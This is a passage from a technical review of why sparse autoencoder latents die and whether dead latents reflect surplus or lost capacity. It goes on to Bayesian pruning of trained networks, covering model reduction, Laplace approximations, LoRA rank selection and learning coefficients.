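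Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, addressed this with an auxiliary loss called AuxK. The training program flags a latent as dead when it has not activated for about 10 million tokens. On each input it then takes the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the error that the live latents left behind:

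$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top dead}} z_j\, d_j$$

The second term gives the dead latents a gradient towards whatever the live ones miss, and it adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training. Ghost gradients, an older technique, work in a similar way and largely stopped the number of dead latents from growing in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025).

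### From 90% dead to 7%

Gao and colleagues found that without any remedy, up to 90% of latents died and the reconstruction error was substantially worse. They cite a dictionary of 34 million latents, trained by Templeton and colleagues, in which only 12 million were alive. In Gao and colleagues' own largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations, only 7% were dead. They credit this low rate to AuxK and to starting each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction.

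The change to the starting weights also substantially lowered reconstruction error in a test on GPT-2 small. This is some evidence against surplus capacity, because a better start should not reduce the error much if the extra latents had nothing useful to represent. It isn't conclusive, since the live latents presumably benefit from a better start too.

The 7% figure doesn't measure surplus either. AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct leftover error, and an SAE always leaves some error, so a low death rate under AuxK doesn't show that all those latents were needed to represent the data. The death rate can also be low when most latents rarely fire. In Baker and Li's variational SAE, 99.3% of latents fired at least once, but 75.4% fired at less than a tenth of the rate that equal use would give.

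### Latents that are dead before training begins

To study why SAEs work well on some models and badly on others, Simon and colleagues trained Top-K SAEs with identical settings on language, image, protein and genome models. Almost no latents died on the language model GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the share of dead latents ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

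In the layers with high death rates, most latents were already dead at initialisation, before the SAE had learned anything about the data. This is evidence against the surplus explanation that those layers have fewer features.

The cause is an offset in the activations. In these layers, a few dimensions have large values that hardly change from token to token. At initialisation the biases are zero, so if $\mu$ is the mean activation vector, a latent's score splits into two parts:

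$$p_j = w_j \cdot \mu + w_j \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large dimension adds about 10 to a latent's score on every input, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10. The other dimensions typically change the score by only about 1, so a latent with the positive weight always has a positive score and one with the negative weight never does.

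Simon and colleagues measure the problem by the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. The expected death rate follows from $\gamma$ in a few steps. For random weight vectors of length one in $d$ dimensions, the constant part of the score varies between latents with a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The varying part has a standard deviation of about $\lVert \sigma \rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across inputs, and in 100,000 inputs its largest value is about 4.26 times that. A latent whose constant part is further below zero than this never gets a positive score. The share of such latents is $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

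Top-K sets a higher bar, because a latent has to rank among the $k$ largest scores on at least one input. With 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, the share that Top-K never selects is about $\Phi(2.42 - 4.26/\gamma)$, an approximation that becomes accurate when $\gamma$ is above about 3. The two formulas give these shares:

| $\gamma$ | Score never positive | Never selected by Top-K |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
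| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and 98% of the autoencoder's latents were dead at initialisation, as the formula predicts. The formula is less accurate for a middle layer of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8 and 83% were dead. That layer's activations include rare extreme values, which probably push some latents above the cutoff.

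Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents dead under Top-K at initialisation, and 0.82 with the share whose score was never positive. $\gamma$ therefore puts the layers in nearly the right order, though it may not give the exact share for each. Tokens with unusually large activations inflate $\sigma$, so Simon and colleagues rescaled every token before calculating $\gamma$. Without that step, the correlation within one image model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61.

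Artificial data give clearer evidence of what makes latents die. Simon and colleagues generated activations from 100 known features, added an offset of adjustable size, and trained SAEs that by default had exactly 100 latents. More latents died as the offset grew, although the number of features stayed the same, so surplus capacity can't explain the increase.

### Why more training doesn't fix it

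An SAE could in principle learn the offset through its bias $b$. In the artificial data, latents with positive scores that were too low for selection mostly recovered within 200,000 steps. The live latents first learned to reconstruct the mean, and then their scores fell, which lowered the cutoff. Latents with negative scores recovered only as the bias approached the mean, and they never recovered when Simon and colleagues froze the bias.

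The bias moves slowly because its gradient, unlike that of the encoder weights, does not grow with the size of the inputs. The live latents therefore capture the mean first, leaving little error to move the bias. On three real models, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance to the mean after 100,000 steps. On the artificial data, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps when $\gamma$ was 30 or more.

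AuxK doesn't solve this problem because it sets negative scores to zero before it reconstructs the error, so a latent with a negative score on every input gets no gradient from AuxK either. It helps by keeping other latents' scores from falling below zero while the cutoff drops. This works when $\gamma$ is between about 10 and 20, but does little at 30 or above, where most of the latents with negative scores had them from the start.

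### Centring the data

If the offset causes dead latents, removing it should reduce their number. Simon and colleagues set the initial bias to the centre of the activations, which has the same effect as subtracting the centre from every input. This cut the share of dead latents at initialisation from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. After training, about 75% of latents in the ESM3 layer were dead with no remedy, about 25% with AuxK and almost none with centring.

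The share of latents that are dead at initialisation depends heavily on how the activations are centred. In one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, 58% were dead without centring. Centring on the mean raised this to 92%, because a small fraction of tokens with extreme activations distorted the mean. Centring on the geometric median, which such tokens hardly affect, left none dead. The layer's activations were the same in all three cases, so none of these percentages can be an estimate of its surplus capacity.

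Centring also made the dictionaries more useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts were closely matched by at least one ESM3 latent. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents matched 73, while a centred one with only 2,048 matched 100. Lost capacity explains this better than surplus capacity does. However, increasing the centred dictionary from 2,048 latents to 8,192 raised the count only to 127, so the added latents contributed much less on average than the first 2,048 did, at least by this measure.

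On the genome model Evo1, centring reduced dead latents at initialisation only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Four of the 4,096 principal components of Evo1's activations hold 99% of the variance. Latents that point along those components get the largest scores, and Top-K rarely or never selects the others. The problem was milder in early layers of four other models, where 21% to 26% of latents were dead at initialisation after centring.

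Whitening, which rescales the principal components to equal variance, reduced initial deaths to zero in all these layers. But this doesn't show that the dead latents were useful for the original task, because whitening changes the loss. A component that once contributed almost nothing to the error now counts as much as the largest. If four directions hold 99% of the variance, many of Evo1's dead latents may have been surplus for reconstructing the original activations. This is the most plausible case of surplus in Simon and colleagues' results.

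Latents can also die for reasons unrelated to the starting point. A strong sparsity penalty killed about 80% of the latents in one centred SAE that began with none dead. *SynthSAEBench* trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial data with 16,384 true features, so ordinary surplus was impossible. When those SAEs kept an average of 15 latents per input, some latents still died despite an auxiliary loss. For the Matryoshka SAE, an auxiliary loss designed for that architecture left fewer dead latents and produced a better SAE. On the same data, SAEs with a gradually introduced penalty on absolute values had no trouble with dead latents.

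### When revival changes very little

Some experiments suggest that dead features show surplus capacity. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained SAEs on a network that reconstructs the directions of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. Their chosen SAE had 1,024 latents for 256 dimensions and kept an average of 16 active per event. Adding AuxK reduced the number of dead latents from 286 to zero but did not materially improve reconstruction. They had already centred and scaled the activations, so an offset in the mean can't have caused the dead latents.

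The 286 latents may not have been surplus, because reviving them could have improved reconstruction only slightly. The SAE reproduces about 99.4% of the variance, so even perfect reconstruction would have gained only another 0.6%. Top-K also fixes the average number of active latents, so a revived latent replaces another one instead of adding to it.

Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-4 give a rough idea of the expected gain. They fitted the reconstruction error to a formula in which one part depends on the number of latents $n$ and the other does not. The first part is proportional to

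$$n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)}$$

For $k = 16$, the exponent is about −0.13. Going from 738 live latents to 1,024 would then reduce this part of the error by about 4%. Four per cent of the remaining 0.6% is less than 0.03% of the variance, which few researchers would call a material change. So the neutrino result is what one would expect even if the revived latents were just as useful as the others. (The formula comes from a very different network, so the figure is only a guide.)

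The same calculation suggests that revival has a larger effect when 90% of the dictionary is dead. With $k = 32$, reviving the dead latents would multiply the number of live ones by ten and reduce this part of the error by about 31%. This fits the substantially worse error that Gao and colleagues saw without remedies. Revival can therefore look useless when 28% of a dictionary is dead and important when 90% is, even if the latents are equally valuable in both cases.

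In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 latents on the weather model GraphCast. For the SAEs with the fewest active latents per input, a larger dictionary made no measurable difference to the error. This could mean that 2,048 latents were enough. But MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the extra latents may never have been able to reduce the error, because these SAEs took the longest to revive their dead latents and some never finished.

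Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, make the stronger claim that losing latents is intrinsic to sparsification. They attached an SAE with 8,192 latents to an image VAE and gradually reduced $k$ from 500 to 50. By the end, 34% of the latents were dead on dSprites and 63% on Shapes3D, while the image error stayed stable. Another 100 epochs of training revived none of the dead latents on dSprites and about 3% on Shapes3D.

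This is weak evidence for a fundamental limit. Dead latents get no gradient from ordinary training, so training for longer probably would not revive them. Roy and colleagues reset inactive latents only when more than half the dictionary was dead, a level that the dictionary trained on dSprites probably never reached. They also counted a latent as dead if it was active on less than 0.1% of inputs, which is about a sixth of the average rate when $k$ is 50. The results don't fit a simple surplus explanation either, because Shapes3D images are more varied than dSprites images and should need more latents, yet more latents died on Shapes3D.

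### What the SAE's loss leaves out

ARD keeps a factor only if it improves the fit by enough to justify its flexibility. A Top-K SAE limits how many latents can be active on each input, but its loss contains only reconstruction error, so it doesn't penalize the number of latents in the dictionary. An L1 penalty doesn't do this either, because it applies to a latent's activations and not to the 1,024 encoder and decoder weights that the latent adds in a 512-dimensional layer.

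An SAE at the minimum of this loss should have hardly any dead latents. In a high-dimensional space, it is often possible to choose encoder weights and a bias that make a dead latent fire only on one unusual training input that the SAE reconstructs badly. There it can replace the weakest active latent and correct the error, which lowers the training loss even if the input was a fluke. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE that keeps one latent per input and reconstructs everything perfectly but reveals nothing about the data's structure. An SAE with dead latents has therefore almost always failed to minimize its loss, though the failure may be harmless if reaching the minimum would lower the loss only slightly.

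ARD and SAEs are more alike in how hard it is to switch a component back on. The standard ARD updates can't restore a component once it reaches zero, even when zero is the wrong value, and a dead latent is similarly stuck. But an ARD column shrinks to zero during the fit, so its zero at least reflects the data and the objective, whereas a latent that was dead from the start keeps its random direction at full length and is dead only because of an unlucky draw of the starting weights.

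When the features are fixed, Faul and Tipping's test can also check ARD's deletions. AuxK resembles half of that test because it trains dead latents on the error left by the live ones. It lacks the test's allowance for flexibility, so it can revive latents but can't identify those that should stay off.

### Separating the two causes

The simplest test would be to change the width of the dictionary. If representing the data takes 5,000 latents, a dictionary of 10,000 should end up with about 5,000 dead, and one of 20,000 with about 15,000 dead. But poor initialisation can produce much the same pattern. With $\gamma = 5$ and $k = 64$, Simon and colleagues' formula gives about 480 live latents at initialisation in a dictionary of 8,192 and about 580 in one of 16,384. As $\gamma$ grows, the number approaches $k$, here 64, at every width, and a researcher could easily mistake that for the number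 of features in the layer. *ELROND* reported slow growth in active latents, which is ambiguous for the same reason.

Wider dictionaries can also be harder to train. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the language model Qwen3-1.7B. For the output of one early attention layer, the larger dictionary explained unusually little of the variance. A larger dictionary can always copy a smaller one and leave the extra latents off, so its best possible reconstruction is at least as good. He and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary splits features into less consistent pieces and is harder to optimise.

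A better test would vary both the starting point and the width, and measure the effect of reviving dead latents. A researcher would first train SAEs of several widths on centred activations, using the same $k$, the same data and a few random starts, and keep the runs with almost no dead latents. Comparing their errors on held-out inputs would show how much each increase in width reduces error. The researcher would then train SAEs without centring, or with unrelated initial encoder and decoder weights, so that many latents die.

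The researcher would then continue training two copies of each damaged SAE, giving both the same total amount of training. One copy would train as before. In the other, the researcher would move the bias to the centre of the data, point the dead latents towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and use AuxK for a while. AuxK should be off for the last part of training, since it could otherwise keep useless latents active. The researcher should compare the two copies' errors on held-out inputs in the original units, even if some runs used whitened data.

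If the revived copy improves by about as much as expected from the first set of runs for that many extra latents, the dead latents were lost capacity. If extra width made almost no difference at that size in the first set, the latents were surplus for reconstruction, whatever caused them to die. The revived latents may also die again once AuxK is off, while centred SAEs of the same width keep their latents alive and have a lower error. That would mean training is stuck near a poor solution and reviving latents late is not enough.

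Reconstruction error shouldn't be the only measure. In *SynthSAEBench*, matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, never had a dead latent and reconstructed the data best, but they matched the true features poorly. They used their extra flexibility to fit the interference between overlapping features. When the test uses artificial data, it should also check whether the revived latents match true features that the live ones had missed.

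## Can Bayesian pruning be applied to a network that is already trained?

In principle, a researcher who has fitted one model with all its parameters can calculate what the evidence would be with some of them removed, without training a second network. This matters for large models, because the cleaner tests of VAEs and SAEs would require repeating the training many times. However, the calculation needs a posterior distribution over the weights, and ordinary training produces only a single value for each weight. The usual ways of building a posterior around those values are least reliable in networks with surplus units, the networks researchers would most want to prune.

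### The evidence for a smaller model

Friston and Penny (2011), in *Post hoc Bayesian model selection*, compare a full model with a reduced one that has the same likelihood but a narrower prior. Removing a parameter $\theta$ means replacing its prior with a spike at zero. Write $p_0(y)$ for the evidence of the reduced model. Because the likelihoods are the same, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p_0(y)}{p(y)} = \frac{p(\theta = 0 \mid y)}{p(\theta = 0)}$$

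The effect of removing a parameter on the evidence can be calculated from the full model's prior and posterior. If the posterior density at zero is higher than the prior density there, the evidence is higher without the parameter. Statisticians call the ratio of these two densities the Savage–Dickey ratio, and the general method is Bayesian model reduction. Neuroscientists now use this method routinely, according to *Bayesian model reduction* (2018).

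Suppose the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s_0$, and the posterior is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $s$. The logarithm of the ratio, which can serve as a removal score, is then

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{s_0}{s} - \frac{m^2}{2s}$$

A positive score favours removal, though some papers use the opposite sign. The first term is the flexibility penalty that removal avoids, and the second measures how clearly the parameter differs from zero. With $s_0 = 1$ and $s = 0.01$, the first term is 2.30. A weight with $m = 0.15$ scores 2.30 − 1.13 = +1.18 and should be removed, while one with $m = 0.25$ scores 2.30 − 3.13 = −0.82 and should be kept. If a parameter's posterior still equals its prior, the data contain no information about it, and its score is exactly zero, which favours neither removing nor keeping it.

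Friston and Penny tested the method on 16 data points that depended on four variables, with eight irrelevant variables added to the model. They scored all 4,096 subsets of the 12 variables from a single fit in under a second, and one model was reasonably clearly the best. They note that researchers usually want a log evidence difference of at least 3, or odds of about 20 to 1. Neither of the two weights above meets that standard.

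The score also differs from ARD in that it compares only two prior variances, $s_0$ and zero, while ARD considers every possible value. For the weight with $m = 0.15$, the best prior variance is about 0.013, which raises the log evidence by 1.40, compared with 1.18 for deletion. ARD would therefore keep this weight under a narrow prior, while model reduction would delete it.

The choice of $s_0$ affects the answer too. Starting with a prior variance of 100 instead of 1 would raise the score of the weight with $m = 0.25$ from −0.82 to +1.44. The wider prior makes the parameter look more wasteful, even with the same data.

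### Removing a whole neuron

For a group of weights with posterior mean vector $m$ and covariance matrix $S$, the score becomes

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|S_0|}{|S|} - \frac{1}{2}m^\top S^{-1} m$$

where $S_0$ is the prior covariance and the bars denote determinants. The group could be all the weights of one neuron, but this needs care. Setting the outgoing weights to zero already silences the neuron. With the exact posterior, adding the incoming weights to the group wouldn't change the score, because they return to their prior once the outgoing weights are zero.

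A Gaussian posterior doesn't behave this way. Suppose a neuron has one outgoing weight that scores −0.82 and 13 incoming weights, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. If the posterior treats the weights as independent, each incoming weight scores −47.7, so removing all 14 weights scores −621. Removing only the outgoing weight leaves the network computing the same function, but scores 620 nats higher. Scoring only the outgoing weights is therefore safer.

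Correlations between neurons cause a different error. Suppose ten neurons have learned the same feature, so the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, and the data put this sum at 1 with a variance of 0.01. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, its posterior mean is about 0.1. When the scores are computed with the full covariance matrix, removing any one neuron scores +0.05, because the other nine can make up the sum, but removing all ten scores −46.5.

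A mean-field posterior has no correlations between weights, so their separate scores add up. Each of the ten weights scores +1.8, which gives a total of +18 for deleting them all. The six vowel neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are a real case of this kind, since each one looked dispensable until all six were removed.

### Pruning in rounds

In *Principled Pruning of Bayesian Neural Networks through Variational Free Energy Minimization*, Beckers, van Erp and colleagues (2022) applied the method to individual weights of mean-field networks. They found that the predicted free energy (the negative ELBO) drifted away from the true value as they removed more weights, and they give two reasons. First, the prediction uses the approximate posterior in place of the exact one, and the resulting errors accumulate over many weights. Second, removing weights changes the model, so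 the posterior of the remaining weights is no longer the best one.

Their remedy is to prune every weight with a favourable score, retrain the network, score the remaining weights again, and repeat until no remaining weight has a favourable score. They tested this on eight standard regression data sets, using networks with 50 hidden units, and on three artificial signals, using a small recurrent network. The table shows results for one of their three training methods. Lower free energy is better. The percentages show the share of weights removed.

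| Data set | Before pruning | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 1,597 | 1,471 (88%) | 1,454 (94%) |
| Power plant | 29,267 | 29,164 (17%) | 28,517 (53%) |
| Yacht | 882 | 656 (78%) | 572 (89%) |
| Sine wave | −1,081 | 39,579 (89%) | −1,221 (93%) |
| Sawtooth wave | −1,042 | −241 (73%) | −1,169 (79%) |

One round improved the free energy in 31 of the 33 combinations of data set and training method. The exceptions were the sine and sawtooth waves in the table, where one round made it much worse. Repeated rounds gave the lowest free energy in every case and also removed more weights.

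Retraining can't undo every mistake, because the algorithm has no step that restores deleted weights. In the example of ten identical neurons, the first round would delete all ten outgoing weights. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may prune some parameters too early, and suggest letting networks grow back as well as shrink. Deleting fewer weights per round would also help, because the remaining weights could compensate for the deleted ones before the next scores are calculated.

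The high removal rates may partly reflect the mean-field approximation's tendency to overprune. Trippe and Turner suggest this tendency as a reason why variational networks compress so well. When the approximation has switched off a unit, the unit's incoming weights are back at their prior and score zero. An outgoing weight with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 scores +4.6, which looks like good evidence for removal. But if the exact posterior of that weight is still wide, its true score is near zero, which favors neither keeping nor removing it, and the apparent evidence for removal comes from the approximation.

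Beckers and colleagues found that many weights were close to their prior after training and had scores near zero. These weights hardly affected accuracy, which justifies deleting them from that network but doesn't show that the data couldn't have supported them.

### Larger networks

*Bayesian sparsification for deep neural networks with Bayesian model reduction* (Marković, Friston and Kiebel, 2023) scaled the method up to image classifiers, including LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network), a six-layer vision transformer, and a network with five hidden layers of 400 neurons each. Training consisted of 50 rounds of 500 steps, with pruning at the start of every round except the first.

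They also added a spike-and-slab prior, which makes the decision to keep a weight depend on how many others in its layer remain. If about 10% of a layer's weights remain, the prior log odds of keeping any one of them are about −2.2. For the weight with a removal score of −0.82, the log odds of keeping it are then −2.2 + 0.82 = −1.4, so the program deletes it, although it would have kept the weight based on the score alone.

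Marković and colleagues found that the pruned networks were about as accurate as the others they tested, and usually had better-calibrated probabilities. They also compared model reduction with a mean-field network whose hierarchical shrinkage prior learns during training how strongly to shrink the weights. Model reduction produced sparser networks, and its training steps were 30% faster on average. In the first layer of LeNet-5, however, the hierarchical prior overpruned, effectively removing two features that model reduction kept.

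*BMRS* (Wright, Igel and Selvan, 2024) removes whole neurons and convolutional filters. It multiplies each structure's output by a random variable between almost zero and 1, learns a posterior for that variable, and calculates the evidence for fixing it near zero. This avoids adding up scores for thousands of weights. Wright and colleagues continued training pretrained networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs with these variables in place. A ResNet-50 lost 87% of its parameters while its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 89.6%, and a vision transformer lost 58% while its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.6%.

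These percentages depend on the prior and the pruning criterion, so they don't measure how much of each network was surplus. With a different reduced prior, the same method removed 67% of the vision transformer, and a simple cut-off on the signal-to-noise ratio removed 73%. Both left accuracy at 94.8%. The advantage of using the evidence is that it shows when to stop pruning. The same signal-to-noise cut-off removed 99.8% of a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST and reduced its accuracy to chance, while the evidence criterion removed 93% and kept accuracy at 85%.

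None of these three studies prunes an ordinary trained network as it stands. Beckers et al. and Marković et al. fit a distribution over the weights from the beginning, while Wright et al. add noise to a pretrained network and train it further.

### Building a posterior around trained weights

The Laplace approximation is the most direct way to get a posterior from an ordinary network. It puts a Gaussian at the trained weights $\theta_*$ and matches its width to the curvature of the loss there:

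$$P = H + \mathrm{diag}(1/s_0), \qquad \ln p(y) \approx \ln p(y, \theta_*) - \frac{1}{2}\ln\left|\frac{P}{2\pi}\right|$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log likelihood, and $P$ is the posterior precision matrix. When the loss rises steeply around a weight, the posterior for that weight is narrow. For a network with a billion weights, $P$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers keep only its diagonal or a compressed block for each layer. The diagonal version ignores correlations between weights, so it would repeat the mistake with the ten identical neurons.

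*Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor* (Dhahri, Immer and colleagues, 2024) uses this evidence during training to learn a separate prior precision for each weight, which is ARD on the scale of a modern network. It then ranks the weights by $P_{ii}\theta_i^2$ and deletes the lowest. This quantity is twice the second term of the removal score, with $s = 1/P_{ii}$ and $m = \theta_i$. The ranking leaves out the first term, so it orders the weights but doesn't determine how many to delete.

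The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 after pruning with this ranking.

| Weights removed | Ordinary training | Training with learned precisions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| 90% | 64.1% | 90.7% |
| 95% | 37.5% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 17.3% | 66.3% |

The two kinds of training gave comparable accuracy before pruning. The data and the architecture were also the same, so both networks could in principle have worked without 95% of their weights. But the ordinary network had spread its computation over weights that weren't necessary. Retraining after pruning recovered only some of the lost accuracy. A test applied after ordinary training can therefore show that a network uses a weight even when another network could fit the same data without it.

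Dhahri and colleagues also learned precisions for whole units and deleted entire structures. For LeNet on Fashion-MNIST, this reduced computation and memory by a factor of 10 to 20 with little loss of accuracy. They point out that the Laplace approximation describes only one peak of the posterior, and that calculating the Hessian can be numerically unstable when the weights have low precision.

### The rank of a fine-tuning update

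Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task, and here the number of components is an explicit choice. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top$$

Each of the $r$ directions pairs one column of $B$ with one row of $A$, much as a factor model pairs loadings with factor values. The rotation problem also occurs here. Because $BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$ for any invertible matrix $R$, the separate directions have no fixed meaning.

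Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, use variational dropout to choose $r$. All the weights of one direction share a ratio of noise variance to squared mean, and they delete the direction if this ratio exceeds about 55. They prove that a variational family with one shared variance per direction removes most of the ambiguity in the directions. If the variances all differ, only reordering the directions or flipping their signs keeps the posterior within the family. In two adapters, ranking the directions by noise gave an order much closer to their ranking by contribution to the update than a random order would be. Restricting the approximation this way is useful, but it also means that the approximation helps determine which directions there are to prune.

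They fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa-V3 on several tasks, starting with 8 or 16 directions in each adapter. The table gives the average number kept, calculated from their percentages.

| Task | Kept from 8 | Kept from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 5.1 | 12.2 |
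| MNLI (like RTE, with far more data) | 7.9 | 15.9 |

Accuracy matched or exceeded that of a rival method with the same average rank. The larger data set also kept more directions, as ARD predicts. But the number kept at least doubled when the starting number doubled. The steady percentages suggest that the method does not find the intrinsic structure of the task, although Doyle and colleagues interpret them as a sign that it does. If CoLA needed about five directions, an adapter that started with 16 should also have ended with about five. MNLI is less informative because almost all of its starting directions were kept. Doyle and colleagues also reduced the weight on the KL penalty slightly for the larger adapters, which may explain part of the increase.

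The method isn't strictly ARD, because it doesn't learn a prior precision for each direction. Doyle and colleagues suggest such a prior as future work. They also tested their method on Llama 2 7B, where it reduced the adapter from 4.48 million parameters to between 2.40 and 3.87 million, depending on the task, with similar accuracy.

A learned prior precision would need a sensible starting scale. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, show that the prior's effect on the network's predictions depends only on $r$ times the fourth power of the prior standard deviation, because each entry of $BA$ is a sum of $r$ products of two random weights. To keep the same effect after doubling $r$, the prior variance must fall by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. That changes the removal score of a well-determined weight by only 0.17 nats, but a direction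 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 weights, so its total score could change by about 1,400 nats.

Other methods avoid this sensitivity by fixing the total number of directions in advance. *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) ranks directions by their signal-to-noise ratio under a variational posterior. Gao and Tan (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation*, use no prior. They start from the hypothesis that each direction's importance is above a threshold, and first remove the directions with the most evidence against it. On models up to Qwen2.5-7B, their method matched or outperformed rival methods with the same budget. Their uncertainty estimates reflect the randomness of training steps rather than the limited amount of data, so they can't show how many directions the data support.

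Bayesian pruning has also been applied to whole language models. *Push Puppet Networks* (Kubinec, 2026) adds a small number of gates during training and learns which layers to keep for any target size, which the user again chooses.

No published study appears to have applied ARD or Bayesian model reduction to the features a language model has learned, such as the directions in an SAE's dictionary. Existing work covers weights, neurons, filters, layers and fine-tuning directions. Whether the evidence supports a particular learned feature is still an open question.

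### Why a Gaussian posterior has the wrong shape

Hidden units are interchangeable, so if the prior treats 50 of them alike, the exact posterior does too, and all 50 have the same exact removal score. That score can show whether 49 units would be better than 50, but not which one to delete. A Laplace approximation can single out a unit only because it covers one peak of the posterior and ignores the equivalent peaks produced by reordering the units.

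Rescaling is a more practical problem. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 2.5 and its outgoing weights by 0.4 leaves the function unchanged. An outgoing weight of 0.25 then becomes 0.1, and the loss becomes steeper around it. Starting from the earlier values of $s$ and $s_0$, the weight's removal score rises from −0.82 to about +0.1, which reverses the pruning decision. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours one of these equivalent settings, but the score is only meaningful if training has reached that setting.

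Rescaling is also a flat direction, a path through weight space along which the loss doesn't change. The curvature along such a path is zero, so the Hessian is singular (its determinant is zero) and the likelihood alone gives an infinite variance. Adding the prior precision makes the variance finite, but it then equals the prior variance.

This can be very misleading, even in a model with two parameters. Suppose the model's output is $abx$ and the true output is always zero. The squared error is proportional to $a^2b^2$, so the fit is perfect whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. With plenty of data, the posterior concentrates around the two axes in a cross shape. At the centre, all second derivatives of the error are zero, so the Laplace approximation returns the prior, even though the data rule out every setting in which both weights are large.

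### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the number of parameters with a quantity that remains valid for such shapes. Let $K$ be the excess loss, meaning how much worse a setting of the weights fits than the best one. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the standard gets stricter. The volume with $K$ below $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, apart from logarithmic factors. For $N$ data points and an average loss of $L_0$ at the best setting, the evidence is then

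$$-\ln p(y) \approx N L_0 + \lambda \ln N$$

up to smaller terms. In a regular model, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters and the formula matches BIC. In a singular model it can be much smaller, so $2\lambda$ works as an effective number of parameters.

The next table gives the exact penalty, in nats, for four models with two parameters, unit Gaussian priors and a likelihood proportional to $e^{-NK/2}$.

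| Excess loss $K$ | Penalty at $N$ = 10,000 | Penalty at $N$ = 1,000,000 | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2 + b^2$ | 9.2 | 13.8 | 1 |
| $a^2$ | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1/2 |
| $(a+b)^2$ | 5.0 | 7.3 | 1/2 |
| $a^2b^2$ | 3.2 | 5.1 | 1/2 |

The first model has two effective parameters and the others have one. A logarithmic correction makes the penalty for the cross-shaped posterior, $a^2b^2$, grow slightly more slowly than $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$. The Laplace approximation at the centre of this posterior would give a penalty of zero for any amount of data.

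A researcher can estimate $\lambda$ for a trained network without calculating a Hessian by sampling weights near the trained ones with probability proportional to $e^{-tK}$. When $t$ is large, the average excess loss of these samples is about $\lambda/t$. The estimate applies only to that region of weight space, and another region that fits equally well may have a different coefficient.

The coefficient $\lambda$ doesn't identify which units are unused. It is 1/2 in both the second and third rows of the table, even though the two networks have different kinds of unused capacity. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the outgoing weights of two units. In the second row, the unit with weight $b$ never activates, so $b$ has no effect. In the third, both units are active and compute the same feature, so only $a + b$ matters. $\lambda$ also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates,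 including a rotation that mixes the units.

Sampling only one unit's weights, with all the others fixed, would give a coefficient for that unit. For the dead unit, varying $b$ never changes the loss, so the coefficient is zero. For the redundant pair, varying $b$ while $a$ stays fixed changes the loss, so the coefficient is 1/2, the same as for a parameter that the network needs. Sampling one unit at a time would therefore find the dead unit but miss the redundant one. When $a$ and $b$ vary together, the coefficient shows that one of the two parameters is spare, but either unit could be deleted.

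## Does inactivity on a sample mean that a neuron or head is unused?

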